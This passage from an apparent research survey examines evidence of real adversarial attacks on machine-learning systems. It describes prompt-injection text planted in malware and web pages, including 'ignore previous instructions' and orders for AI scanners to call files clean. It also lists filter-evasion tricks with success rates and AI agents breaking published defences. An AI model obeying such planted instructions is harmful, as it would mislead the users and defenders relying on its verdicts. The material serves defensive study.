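Other attackers have put similar text into software packages that programmers download. ESET cites one campaign in which the attackers included instructions for any AI model reading the package to report it as clean. In another case, the main file repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's memory before it reached the malicious part.

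These comments are good evidence that the attackers intended to defeat AI tools. A comment has no effect when a program runs, so whoever wrote it must have expected someone or something to read it, and these comments address AI models openly or contain material that only an AI model's safety rules would react to. UAC-0099 had also checked victims' computers for well-known analysis tools, so trying to defeat an AI tool fits its past behavior. The intent is less clear in an early case described in Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025). That malware contained an instruction to ignore all previous instructions, but the file looked like an isolated component or an experiment, and the researchers could only speculate about the developer's motives.

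There is much less evidence that these attempts succeed. Check Point's researchers showed that the instruction in their sample failed against some language models. ESET does not claim that GuardBreaker worked on anyone. Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, so a typical comment probably succeeds less often. The figure also covers only the model's answer, which a security product may combine with other checks.

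A 35% chance of misleading the model would still be useful to an attacker if adding the text took no effort. A defender could reduce that chance by running the model on the file several times. If three runs were independent, the text would mislead all three only 4% of the time. Runs of one model on the same file are unlikely to be independent, though, so using different models would probably help more than repeating the same one.

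GuardBreaker succeeds if the surrounding software treats a file as harmless when the model refuses to give a verdict. If the software sends the file to a person instead, the comment has drawn attention to malware that might otherwise have passed. ESET therefore recommends that a missing answer trigger further checks and that systems not rely solely on one language model to decide whether code is safe.

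Defenders can detect such text when their scanners already know how to recognise it. Fetterman argues that they can always detect it, because it has to be readable to influence a model. But a search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would find many of these samples and miss GuardBreaker, whose comment contains no instruction to the analyst. Talos also found its samples by looking for embedded language, so the 84 samples cannot be used to estimate how much malware contains such text or how many variants the search missed.

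In these cases, the attackers wrote or copied plain sentences and did not need gradients. They still targeted the model itself, so their simple methods do not show that attackers ignore machine learning.

### Instructions planted on web pages

Anyone with a website can plant instructions on it for AI systems to read. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions. More than half of the matches were harmless, such as tutorials on prompt injection. After manual checks, 12,075 instructions remained, on 9,676 pages (about one in 124,000) and 285 hosts (about one in 87,000).

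The site's own operator had placed the instruction in four out of five cases. Visitors had added only 220, in places such as comment sections. The usual worry about prompt injection, by contrast, is that an outsider will slip text into a page the victim trusts.

The researchers found another 3,300 instructions through two search engines for internet-connected machines and sorted the whole collection by apparent purpose. An instruction could have more than one purpose, so the counts for each purpose add up to more than the total of 15,387.

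| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secret data | 13 | 10 |

Instructions in the first row are typically requests for random numbers or endless repetition. Khodayari and colleagues class them as offensive, but a site owner might write the same thing in self-defence, to ruin the data of an uninvited scraper. Clearly criminal uses are rare. Thirteen instructions were meant to extract secrets, and 157 were meant to make the system run commands, such as one that deletes a database. Another 48 promoted job candidates to software that screens applications.

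Most of the text is also formulaic. 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, and 99% of the instructions directly tell the model to abandon its current task. The 99% figure is partly a result of the method, because the researchers searched for phrases that do this. Their search would miss an attacker who worded a false claim as ordinary product information.

The researchers tested the planted instructions in 5,200 trials in which 13 language models summarised web pages. Smaller models given the page as plain text followed the instructions most often, in up to 8% of trials. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. A model that only summarises pages can do little harm, but the same rate could do more harm with an agent that can send email or make payments. The contest entrants who could refine their attacks also succeeded more often than these templates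 did.

Google ran a similar search on two to three billion archived pages a month, excluding social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek reports that Google looked for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's findings that most people writing the injections seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, and that none of the common attacks matched the advanced methods in recent research. Some pages contained instructions for AI assistants to delete every file on the user's computer, an attack Google thought unlikely to succeed.

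The category that Google considered malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That is fast for three months, but a small category can grow by a third with few new pages. Other observers already see more serious use. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, documented 22 techniques on live websites in March 2026, with targets that included AI systems that summarise pages or review advertisements.

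### From planted text to documented harm

Counts of planted instructions show that people attempt prompt injection. Showing that an attack harmed a deployed assistant's user requires a record of the assistant reading the instruction and acting on it, which usually only the assistant's operator has.

Incident databases now include attacks aimed at language models, which hardly anyone used for security work when Apruzzese and colleagues did their search in 2022. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) describes macOS.Gaslight, malware containing fake system messages meant to make an AI tool misread the file or give up. The entry reports that these effects occurred and enabled data theft. But its summary is labelled "AI generated" and names no victim whose AI tool failed, so it is better evidence that attackers tried this method than that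 it worked.

Casework from security companies comes closer to counting harm. Sophos reviewed a year of its customers' security cases up to June 2026 and found 86 that its staff had tagged as involving AI, of which 34 were tagged correctly. In nearly all of those 34, attackers had built fake versions of products such as Claude, ChatGPT or Copilot and tricked people into installing malware. Tricking the AI tools themselves was evidently less common among the cases Sophos noticed.

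### Successes that leave no record

Every study so far depends on somebody noticing the attack. This particularly limits the phishing study, because the researchers examined only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. An attacker who follows the gradient can keep changing the page until the detector classifies it as harmless with high confidence, and then no analyst sees it.

Suppose phishers send a detector 10,000 pages with blurred logos and 1,000 pages built with gradients. The numbers in the table are invented.

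| | Blurred logos | Gradient-built |
|---|---|---|
| Pages sent | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Detector confidently blocks | 8,500 | 40 |
| Detector is uncertain | 1,000 | 10 |
| Detector confidently accepts | 500 | 950 |

The pages a detector is uncertain about can't show by themselves how common gradient-built pages are among those that get through. In a hypothetical case, an analyst finds a hundred uncertain pages with blurred logos for every gradient-built one and concludes that gradients hardly matter, even though gradient-built pages make up about two-thirds of those that get through. No evidence suggests that the real numbers look like this.

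The collection that Ji and colleagues used avoids part of this problem because a page could be included whether or not their seven detectors flagged it, but someone still had to report the page. The researchers also could not open 61% of the 15.7 million addresses they received, often because the site had already shut down. Phishers who moved quickly or were never reported are missing from both studies.

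Reviewers may also fail to recognise a gradient attack. Apruzzese and colleagues judged screenshots by eye, and the classic adversarial example looks the same as the original. A gradient attack that makes visible changes may be no easier to identify. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on an Android detector uses full knowledge of the model, but it leaves behind only ordinary code from harmless apps. Similarly, a phisher could use a substitute model's gradients to decide how far to blur a logo, and an analyst looking at the result couldn't tell that gradients were involved.

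Attackers who use prompt injection write down what they want the model to do, so anyone who reads the injected text can identify the attack and its purpose. Prompt injection will therefore make up a larger share of known attacks than of all attacks.

Companies also disclose little. The phishing evidence covers a single month of data from one detector, whose maker is unnamed. Apruzzese and colleagues published the 100 screenshots so others can check their labels, but companies have few reasons to publish examples of attacks they missed. Repeated citation can make the evidence look broader than it is. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new observations.

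The paper acknowledges that the only way to be certain how someone made a page would be to ask the attacker, and the poster concedes, "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!" It calls for forensic methods for determining from an adversarial example how its maker produced it.

Until such methods exist, the best argument for the thesis is that attackers often have little incentive to use gradients. The phishers in the 2022 study had no access to the detector's parameters, received its verdicts slowly and could interfere with it by blurring a logo, so gradients would have added work for little gain. The argument is much weaker where an operator publishes the model it uses, as Google did with Gmail's file-type router, or where defenders have already blocked the simple tricks. Investigators looking for the first confirmed gradient attack by a criminal should start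 with these cases.

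## Surveys of practitioners and the cost of attack

People who run models may know of attacks that were never publicly reported. Several research groups have asked them what attacks they have seen and how much access outsiders have to their models. The answers are also relevant to the cost of an attack, which research papers seldom report.

### Attacks that practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, mainly machine-learning engineers and security incident responders. Interviewees at 25 of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their models and wanted guidance. The interviews show how unprepared companies were in 2020, but they did not measure how often those companies were attacked. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a study of 15 practitioners at European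 start-ups, found evidence of semi-automated fraud against models in use.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* to estimate how common such incidents are. They recruited participants first through personal contacts and then mostly by messaging members of online machine-learning communities. The anonymous questionnaire asked whether participants had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI systems and, if so, what had happened. Twenty-four (17.3%) said they had.

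| What they described | Participants |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach, possibly unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Only five participants (3.6%) clearly described an attack on machine learning. Even that count may be too high, because two of the three evasion cases involved self-driving systems that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third case, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances.

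The table also misses at least one relevant case, a query attack carried out by hand. When asked about a privacy attack, a participant wrote that users had tried different comments to learn what triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, and had shared the results with each other.

Before naming any attacks, Grosse and colleagues asked participants about their most pressing security challenges. Participants mentioned evasion three times and ordinary security problems, such as access control, 35 times. Participants who later dismissed evasion mostly said that outsiders couldn't reach the necessary data, that the attack didn't fit their application, or that nobody had a motive.

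### How much access outsiders have

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners, recruited through social media, LinkedIn and Slack groups, about outsiders' access to one of their projects. Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, which a white-box attack requires. A larger share, 34.6%, reported the access that a black-box attack needs. Another 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs without seeing any output, which rules out a query attack but not a transfer attack.

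The table shows how many queries participants allowed. The last column sorts 11 published query attacks by the smallest number of queries each needed.

| Queries allowed | Participants | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

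Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers have concentrated on a query range that is rare in practice, and they recommend attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. Adding up the rows shows that a 1,000-query attack would fit the limits of 24.1% of participants, and a 100-query attack would fit those of 28.9%. Most of the research attacks are therefore nearly as usable as a 100-query attack would be. The larger obstacle is that many systems accept no outside queries.

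The participants' data also differed from research data. Just over half of them worked with 10 to 1,000 features per input, far fewer than a typical photograph has. Many tiny changes can add up across an image, so results from image classifiers may exaggerate how vulnerable models with fewer features are to such changes.

Nearly half of the participants (48.1%) took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an outsider can use it as an obvious substitute for developing a transfer attack, even if the finished model is secret. Participants who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders significantly less access, which suggests that the business has more say over access than the security team does.

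### What self-report can't show

Practitioners can only report attacks they noticed. In the 2023 questionnaire, participants rated how likely they were to notice an attack on a scale from 1 to 100, but the answers were spread evenly around 50, and Grosse and colleagues judged them too uninformative to use. Nobody can therefore estimate the number of actual attacks from the number reported.

The percentages also count people rather than attacks, so someone whose spam filter faces thousands of evasion attempts a day adds as much to the total as someone who saw one attempt in five years. Participation was also voluntary. Nine people declined after seeing the 2022 questionnaire because they knew too little, had never encountered the problem or thought it irrelevant to their field, so the 17.3% may be too high. It may also be too low, because another person declined for confidentiality reasons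 and up to 35 participants had only academic experience.

Ratings of concern are even weaker evidence. Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack, in which altered training data would delete a model that nobody had trained yet. Participants rated it as significantly less relevant than the real attacks, but some reported high concern. A more recent interview study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), also deals largely with attitudes, and set out to test whether a background in security, machine learning or privacy affects how much people worry.

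Collections of incidents avoid some of these problems. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with newly gathered cases, for a total of 32 AI security incidents. Many of them stemmed from neglect of ordinary security and privacy practices. Published accounts usually gave too little detail about the company and its application to establish the attacker's motives. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) adds that incident reporting still lacks practical standards.

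### What researchers count

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from the 1,549 papers at the four conferences. Of the 88, 78 studied only deep learning, and just three gave a cost in money. A later review, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), used 359 papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024, but it covered AI security and safety in general, so the two totals don't show how fast research on adversarial machine learning grew.

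The lack of prices matters more than the preference for deep learning. Researchers usually report a proxy for cost, such as the number of queries in MLSEC or the seconds needed to generate a realistic malware sample, and an operator cannot determine from either whether an attack would be profitable.

### The cheapest route

An attacker who wants money will compare an attack on the model with every other way of getting the same result. If a successful attempt is worth $G$, succeeds with probability $p$ and costs $c$, and if the attack took $F$ to develop and the attacker uses it $n$ times, the expected profit per attempt is

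$$\text{profit} = pG - c - \frac{F}{n}.$$

Suppose an online marketplace uses models to block counterfeit listings, and each listing that gets through earns the seller $100 (an invented figure). The seller can reword the text, buy established accounts that attract less scrutiny, or pay an expert to develop an attack on the image classifier.

| Route | Development | Cost per listing | Success | Profit per listing, 100 listings | Profit per listing, 1,000 listings |
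|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the text | $0 | $5 | 40% | $35 | $35 |
| Buy accounts | $0 | $30 | 60% | $30 | $30 |
| Attack the image classifier | $20,000 | $1 | 80% | −$121 | $59 |

A small seller rewords the text. The image attack becomes the best choice only from 455 listings, although it works twice as often.

Suppose adversarial training reduces the success rate of the image attack to 30%. The small seller never used this attack, so nothing changes for them. The large seller's profit from it drops to $9, so they switch to rewording, and 400 of the 1,000 listings get through instead of 800. The training is worthwhile if blocking the additional 400 listings saves the marketplace more than the training costs. Reducing the success rate below 30% would add nothing, because the large seller has already stopped using the image attack. Google had a similar goal for Gmail's file-type router,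 which only had to stop being the weakest part of the system.

An operator can use this rule to decide when to stop hardening a model, but it can give a misleading picture of the benefit of hardening. If the marketplace improves its text filter so that rewording works only 10% of the time, the small seller buys accounts instead. The seller then earns $5 less per listing, but 60% of the listings get through, up from 40%. Attackers choose the most profitable route, which may not be the least harmful to the operator, so the operator has to work out which route they will choose next.

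### Do most applications need robust models?

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025), a paper for the AI, Ethics, and Society conference (AIES), argues that most real applications may have no immediate need for robust models, because other controls are often cheaper and a robust model takes more computing to train and makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues put the extra computing at 100 to over 1,000 times that of normal training, far above the 8 to 10 times that Dyrmishi and colleagues cite.

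Their break-even test resembles the earlier one for image benchmarks but lets the two kinds of error differ in cost. It assumes that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that a robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on any others. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost through robust training, $p$ now the share of inputs that are attacks, and $c_n$ and $c_a$ the costs of an ordinary error and of a successful attack. Leaving out training costs, the robust model is the better choice when

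$$z < \frac{c_a\,pA}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}.$$

When both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to $z < pA$. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Few robust models do that well. But if a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the limit rises to 8.7 points, above the average loss of 7.9 points that Bunzel found among robust CIFAR-10 models. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the ratio of the two costs, which each operator has to estimate.

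The researchers also sort attacks by how practical they are. They rate white-box evasion as impractical because someone with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, someone who could secretly alter a medical scan could more easily alter the patient's record, and malware authors can disguise their files with off-the-shelf packing tools. However, they rate evasion with partial or no knowledge as realistic, and by the paper's own definition a robust model would be an important defence against it. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement rather than measured attack rates.

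The argument therefore depends on whether other controls are enough. Raff and colleagues suggest making access harder (for example, by requiring a credit card), adding handwritten rules, retraining regularly so that attacks go out of date, and checking a random sample of predictions against careful human labels. The random checks are particularly useful because the checkers only have to recognise a wrong answer, not the attack that caused it. If 3% of sampled answers are wrong, successful attacks can't make up much more than 3% of the traffic, whatever method the attackers used.

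Some systems can't use these controls. Researchers got malware past the antivirus product Cylance by working out which strings its list of trusted software relied on and adding them to malicious files. Anyone could install the product and study it at home, where the company couldn't limit queries or close accounts. Raff and colleagues agree that robust machine learning was one of the few workable defences here. The controls are also hard to apply to a user who posts one forbidden picture from a genuine account.

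In other cases the controls were possible but not in place. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax system's face recognition, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues say that fingerprints, or in-person registration with a cryptographic key, would have largely prevented this. They are probably right, and training the model against small pixel changes would have done little to stop a deepfake.

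Kumar and colleagues found that only six of 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Raff and colleagues treat this as a reason to start with something easier, but an organisation without those staff may also have nobody to audit predictions or watch for odd queries. They make a good case for spending money on ordinary controls first, supported by the 32 collected incidents, but a less convincing one that operators who haven't yet done so are safe. They also make broad exceptions for governments and their suppliers, banks and other targets that offer large rewards, and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They recommend that everyone else put robustness on a long-term plan, because attackers will turn to the model once the easier routes are closed.

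### AI agents and the price of expertise

The image attack on the hypothetical marketplace costs $20,000 to develop because it needs an expert. If an AI agent could do the same work for $500, the attack would become a better choice than rewording at 12 listings instead of 455, and the small seller would use it too.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this kind of work unaided. It contains 51 implementations of published defences for image classifiers and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a fixed perturbation limit. It succeeds if the defended model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

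The best agent against the published defences in March 2025 used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 (about 21%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only about 13% of the published defences. Most of the difficulty was in the programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, and got the gradient-sign step to work on 13. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have.

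The scores had risen by the time the work appeared at a machine-learning conference that July. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, and that several agents together broke 37% of the defences and 87% of the exercises. These models are now more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

The attacks were already cheap in the March tests, where the average price ranged from $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 with OpenAI's o1. At a success rate of 13%, $0.51 per attempt comes to about $4 per broken defence. That figure excludes the expertise that went into the agent. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, and Carlini and colleagues got results only after dividing the task into the steps that a human expert would follow. Once such an agent has been built, however,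 people without that expertise can use it.

The benchmark also gives agents the defence's code and the model, which most outsiders don't have. In the profit formula, it measures a fall in $F$. An attacker still pays $c$ for every account a platform closes, and has to turn altered pixels into something that survives the rest of the system. Agents might also lower those costs, for instance by inventing new disguises for a phishing page, but *AutoAdvExBench* doesn't test that. A lower $F$ also helps defenders, who can use the same agents to run adaptive tests on their own defences.

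Some testers have begun to publish what it costs to attack deployed models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that its testers broke the misuse safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but could not break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests covered chatbot safeguards, not spam or malware classifiers, but operators of either would need to know the cost of an attack in dollars.

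## Metamorphic testing of content moderation systems

Misspelling an insult to get it past a filter takes no development work. Operators can automatically make thousands of similar changes and count how often their filter misses the result. Deciding how the filter should have classified each message is harder. Nobody can label every message someone might write, but a person who has judged one message abusive can be fairly sure it is still abusive with two letters swapped.

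In software testing, the oracle problem is the lack of a way to tell whether each output is correct. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, gets around this problem by checking outputs against each other.

### How a metamorphic test works

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication. For two inputs it is

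$$R_i(x_1,x_2)\;\Rightarrow\;R_o\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)$$

where $f$ is the system under test. If the inputs are related as $R_i$ states, the outputs must be related as $R_o$ states. In content moderation, $R_i$ is usually "$x_2$ is a disguised copy of $x_1$" and $R_o$ is "the verdicts are the same". Some relations require a change instead. For example, adding a negation to a film review should change the sentiment that a classifier reports.

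If the inputs satisfy the input relation $R_i$ but the outputs break the output relation $R_o$, at least one output is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. The method can't detect an error that both outputs share. For example, a filter that approves every message never violates a relation that requires equal verdicts.

Testers of moderation systems avoid this problem by starting with messages that people have already labelled toxic. Suppose a forum bans "pineapple" as an insult. The tester submits "you pineapple", and if the filter blocks it, the message becomes a seed. A program then generates ten variants of the seed, such as "you pineαpple" and "you pine apple", and submits each one. If the filter lets three through, the error finding rate (EFR) is 30%. The developer can then label those three as insults, add them to the training data and retrain the filter. This is a kind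 of adversarial retraining in which the altered inputs come from a list of rules rather than a search for the model's weaknesses.

### Eleven ways to disguise a message

The test is realistic only if its rules match what users do. For *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) therefore began with 2,000 messages from public collections of tweets, text-message spam, comments on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and Chinese abuse. Three annotators judged 1,476 of them toxic and thought the writers had altered 121 of those (8.2%) to get past a filter. The researchers sorted the alterations into eleven kinds and wrote a relation for each, in English and Chinese.

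| Alteration | Harmless example | Share of the 121 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike character | pineapple → pineαpple | 12.3% |
| One letter split into two | winter → vvinter | 5.0% |
| Two letters merged into one | corn → com | 0.8% |
| Extra characters | melon → mellloon | 13.2% |
| Masked character | melon → m*lon | 7.4% |
| Swapped characters | melon → meoln | 4.1% |
| Word in another language | hello → hola | 14.9% |
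| Sound-alike word | night → nite | 36.4% |
| Abbreviation | as soon as possible → ASAP | 15.7% |
| Word split by a space | melon → mel on | 6.6% |
| Harmless text around the message | an advert inside a basketball report | 2.5% |

The shares add up to 119%, so some writers evidently combined methods. Some relations are based on a single message, which is 0.8% of the 121. The annotators also had to guess the writers' intentions. People wrote "nite" in text messages long before they had filters to evade, so the two largest shares, for sound-alikes and abbreviations, may include some ordinary slang.

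The MTTM program produces test cases by finding the 20 words in each collection that are most typical of toxic text and altering every occurrence. Two annotators rated 1,100 of the altered messages on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 4.51 for whether the message was still toxic and 4.12 for whether a real user might write it.

### What the commercial text filters missed

Wang and colleagues tested Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, and the moderation services of Baidu and Huawei. The highest error-finding rates (EFRs) were 83.9% for Perspective, 82.5% for Huawei and 52.2% for Baidu (the paper's summary gives 51%). Two published research models did worse, with EFRs of up to 91.2%.

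All three commercial maximums come from abbreviation, one of the weaker relations. For English, the program replaced target words with their first letters, which would turn "you pineapple" into "you p". A filter may well be right to let this through. The annotators' high average for toxicity covers all eleven alterations, so the score for this one could be much lower. But the case against the filters doesn't depend on abbreviations, since sound-alike words alone had an EFR of 73.4% against Google's abuse detection and 77.4% against Huawei's.

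The EFR also leaves out every message that the filter missed before anyone altered it. If a filter catches a share $c$ of unaltered toxic messages, and altering a missed message never causes the filter to catch it, the share it catches after an alteration is

$$c\,(1-\text{EFR}).$$

The table applies this to each service, using whichever single alteration worked best.

| Service and content | Caught unaltered | Highest EFR | Caught after that alteration |
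|---|---|---|---|
| Google, abuse | 80% | 83.9% | 13% |
| Google, sexual text | 31% | 51.6% | 15% |
| Baidu, abuse | 65% | 38.0% | 40% |
| Baidu, spam | 28% | 52.2% | 13% |
| Baidu, sexual text | 59% | 42.4% | 34% |
| Huawei, abuse | 39% | 77.4% | 9% |
| Huawei, spam | 29% | 82.5% | 5% |
| Huawei, sexual text | 55% | 49.3% | 28% |

Baidu's spam filter and Google's abuse filter catch the same share of disguised messages. Baidu's has a much better EFR, but it catches a far smaller share of undisguised messages. More than 70% of the spam got past Baidu and Huawei undisguised, though the companies may define spam differently from the people who compiled the collection.

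Some of the differences between services probably come from simple text cleaning. Putting symbols inside words fooled Google's abuse filter 57.1% of the time but never fooled Baidu's. Splitting words with spaces worked 68.2% of the time on Google and never on Baidu or Huawei. Wang and colleagues point to a Baidu patent that describes removing unusual characters and converting decorative lettering to normal text before classification. Such cleaning can defeat every variant of an alteration at once, and a customer without access to the filter's model can still clean messages before sending them. It is less useful against sound-alikes and translated words, which a program that removes symbols can't distinguish from ordinary words.

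### Retraining a text classifier on its failures

The companies don't let customers retrain their models, so Wang and colleagues tested retraining on their own classifier. They trained BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, to detect abuse in tweets. Then they took 300 altered messages that had fooled it, added them to the training data (an increase of about 2%), and trained it again.

Retraining reduced the EFR from 71.3% to 0% for look-alike characters, from 81.4% to 3.5% for combinations of two alterations, and from 76.2% to 5.9% for translated words, the worst case after retraining. Accuracy on unaltered tweets fell from 91.5% to 91.2%, which seems a small loss compared with that from adversarial training on images.

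But the retrained classifier faced the same kinds of alteration it had trained on, applied to the same short list of words. For several of the relations, the program always picks the closest substitute, so it alters a given word the same way every time. Twenty target words then produce only about twenty altered words for each of those relations, and training on 300 failures could have exposed the classifier to most of them. It may have memorized those spellings without getting better at recognizing altered words in general. A user who chose a different Greek letter, or altered a word outside the list, might fool it as easily as before. Similarly, film-review classifiers trained on misspellings gained only limited protection against TextFooler's synonyms.

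The researchers expect retraining to help commercial filters too, because the underlying models are similar. That is plausible, but those filters combine models with rules, and a service that already cleans its text has fewer easy failures to fix.

A second problem is that all 300 added messages were labeled "toxic". The training data therefore contained strange spellings almost only in abuse, so the classifier could reduce its EFR by treating strange spelling as a sign of abuse. The 91.2% accuracy was measured on unaltered tweets, so it can't be used to detect this problem. Wang and colleagues did not test harmless messages with the same alterations.

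To see why that test matters, suppose a platform handles 100,000 messages, of which 5,000 are toxic, and users have disguised 400 of the toxic ones. If retraining cuts the EFR from 70% to 3%, the filter catches 268 more of the disguised messages. Now suppose 5% of the 95,000 harmless messages contain slang, typing errors or foreign words. If the retrained filter wrongly blocks an extra 6% of these 4,750 messages, it adds 285 false alarms, more than the extra toxic messages it catches. Testers could measure such false alarms with little effort by applying each alteration to harmless seeds and checking whether the verdict stays "harmless".

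### Screenshots of text

People can also post toxic text as a picture, which lets them change its font, layout and angle as well as its spelling. For *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 5,000 pictures from Twitter, Instagram and the Chinese platforms Weibo and Tieba. Annotators judged 240 of them to be toxic and deliberately altered. The resulting test program, OASIS, has 21 relations. It takes a toxic sentence, draws it as a picture and applies one alteration.

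The researchers ran OASIS on services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in March 2023. Error finding rates (EFRs) ranged from 0% to 100%. The table gives the results for abusive text under the five most common alterations and one of the rarest.

| Alteration | Share of the 240 pictures | Google | Microsoft | Alibaba | Baidu | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribbled over | 46.3% | 6% | 18% | 34% | 34% | 12% |
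| Text reversed | 14.9% | 8% | 4% | 48% | 22% | 26% |
| Blurred | 14.6% | 90% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Picture rotated | 7.9% | 0% | 2% | 16% | 100% | 18% |
| Mirrored | 7.5% | 100% | 86% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Each letter rotated | 0.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 48% |

The services handled scribbling, the most common alteration, fairly well. Rotating each letter separately defeated four of the five services completely, but it appeared in only one of the 240 pictures. Six other alterations also appeared in only one picture each. The headline figure of 100% is therefore weak evidence of how often users get disguised pictures through. Google's EFR for abuse averages 56% over the 21 alterations. Weighting each alteration by how often it appeared in the collected pictures lowers the average to 35%.

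For Perspective in the MTTM results, the same calculation instead raises the figure from about 50% to 61%, because sound-alike words were both common and effective. An operator needs the weighted figure to estimate current losses. But users' habits can change, since anyone who learns that rotated letters always work has a reason to start using them.

Each result also applies to only one strength of alteration. OASIS rotates pictures by 45 degrees and cuts off the bottom 30% when it crops them, and a service that fails at 45 degrees might succeed at 20. Results for blurring need particular care because heavy blurring makes text unreadable to people too. Twenty paid volunteers gave the altered pictures an average toxicity score of 4.46 out of 5, but they saw only ten examples of each alteration.

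To check that the services worked, Wang and colleagues gave them 150 ordinary toxic pictures from the internet, which they detected 97.8% of the time on average. The failures therefore came mainly from the alterations, at least if those pictures resemble the text screenshots that OASIS produces.

Retraining was less effective than with plain text. The researchers used a system in which the program Tesseract reads the words in a picture and a BERT classifier judges them, and they retrained both parts on 1,000 failures. The fall in EFR from 100% to 6% given in the paper's introduction is the result for rotated letters. Across the 20 alterations with published results, the EFR after retraining was between 4% and 36%. Mirrored text remained the hardest, followed by text hidden among harmless words (28%) and blurred text (24%).

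### Altered speech

Audio filters usually convert speech to text and then classify the text, so a voice effect can evade them by causing transcription errors. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, collected 2,000 altered clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok, of which 1,603 passed the annotators' checks. Their 14 metamorphic relations include changes of speed and pitch, echo, added noise, sound-alike words and stuttering. Some of the clips were text messages read aloud by a text-to-speech program, so the collection doesn't only record what users do.

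The resulting program, MTAM, had average EFRs of 51.1% against Tencent's service, 38.6% against Gladia's, 35.1% against Baidu's, 18.3% against AssemblyAI's and 16.7% against Nextdata's. Individual effects varied widely. Ring modulation, which multiplies the recording by a steady tone and makes a voice sound metallic, was the most reliable, with EFRs between 44% and 100% across the services. A user who didn't know which service a platform used would do best to start with it. Distortion worked almost every time against Baidu's service but almost never against Nextdata's.

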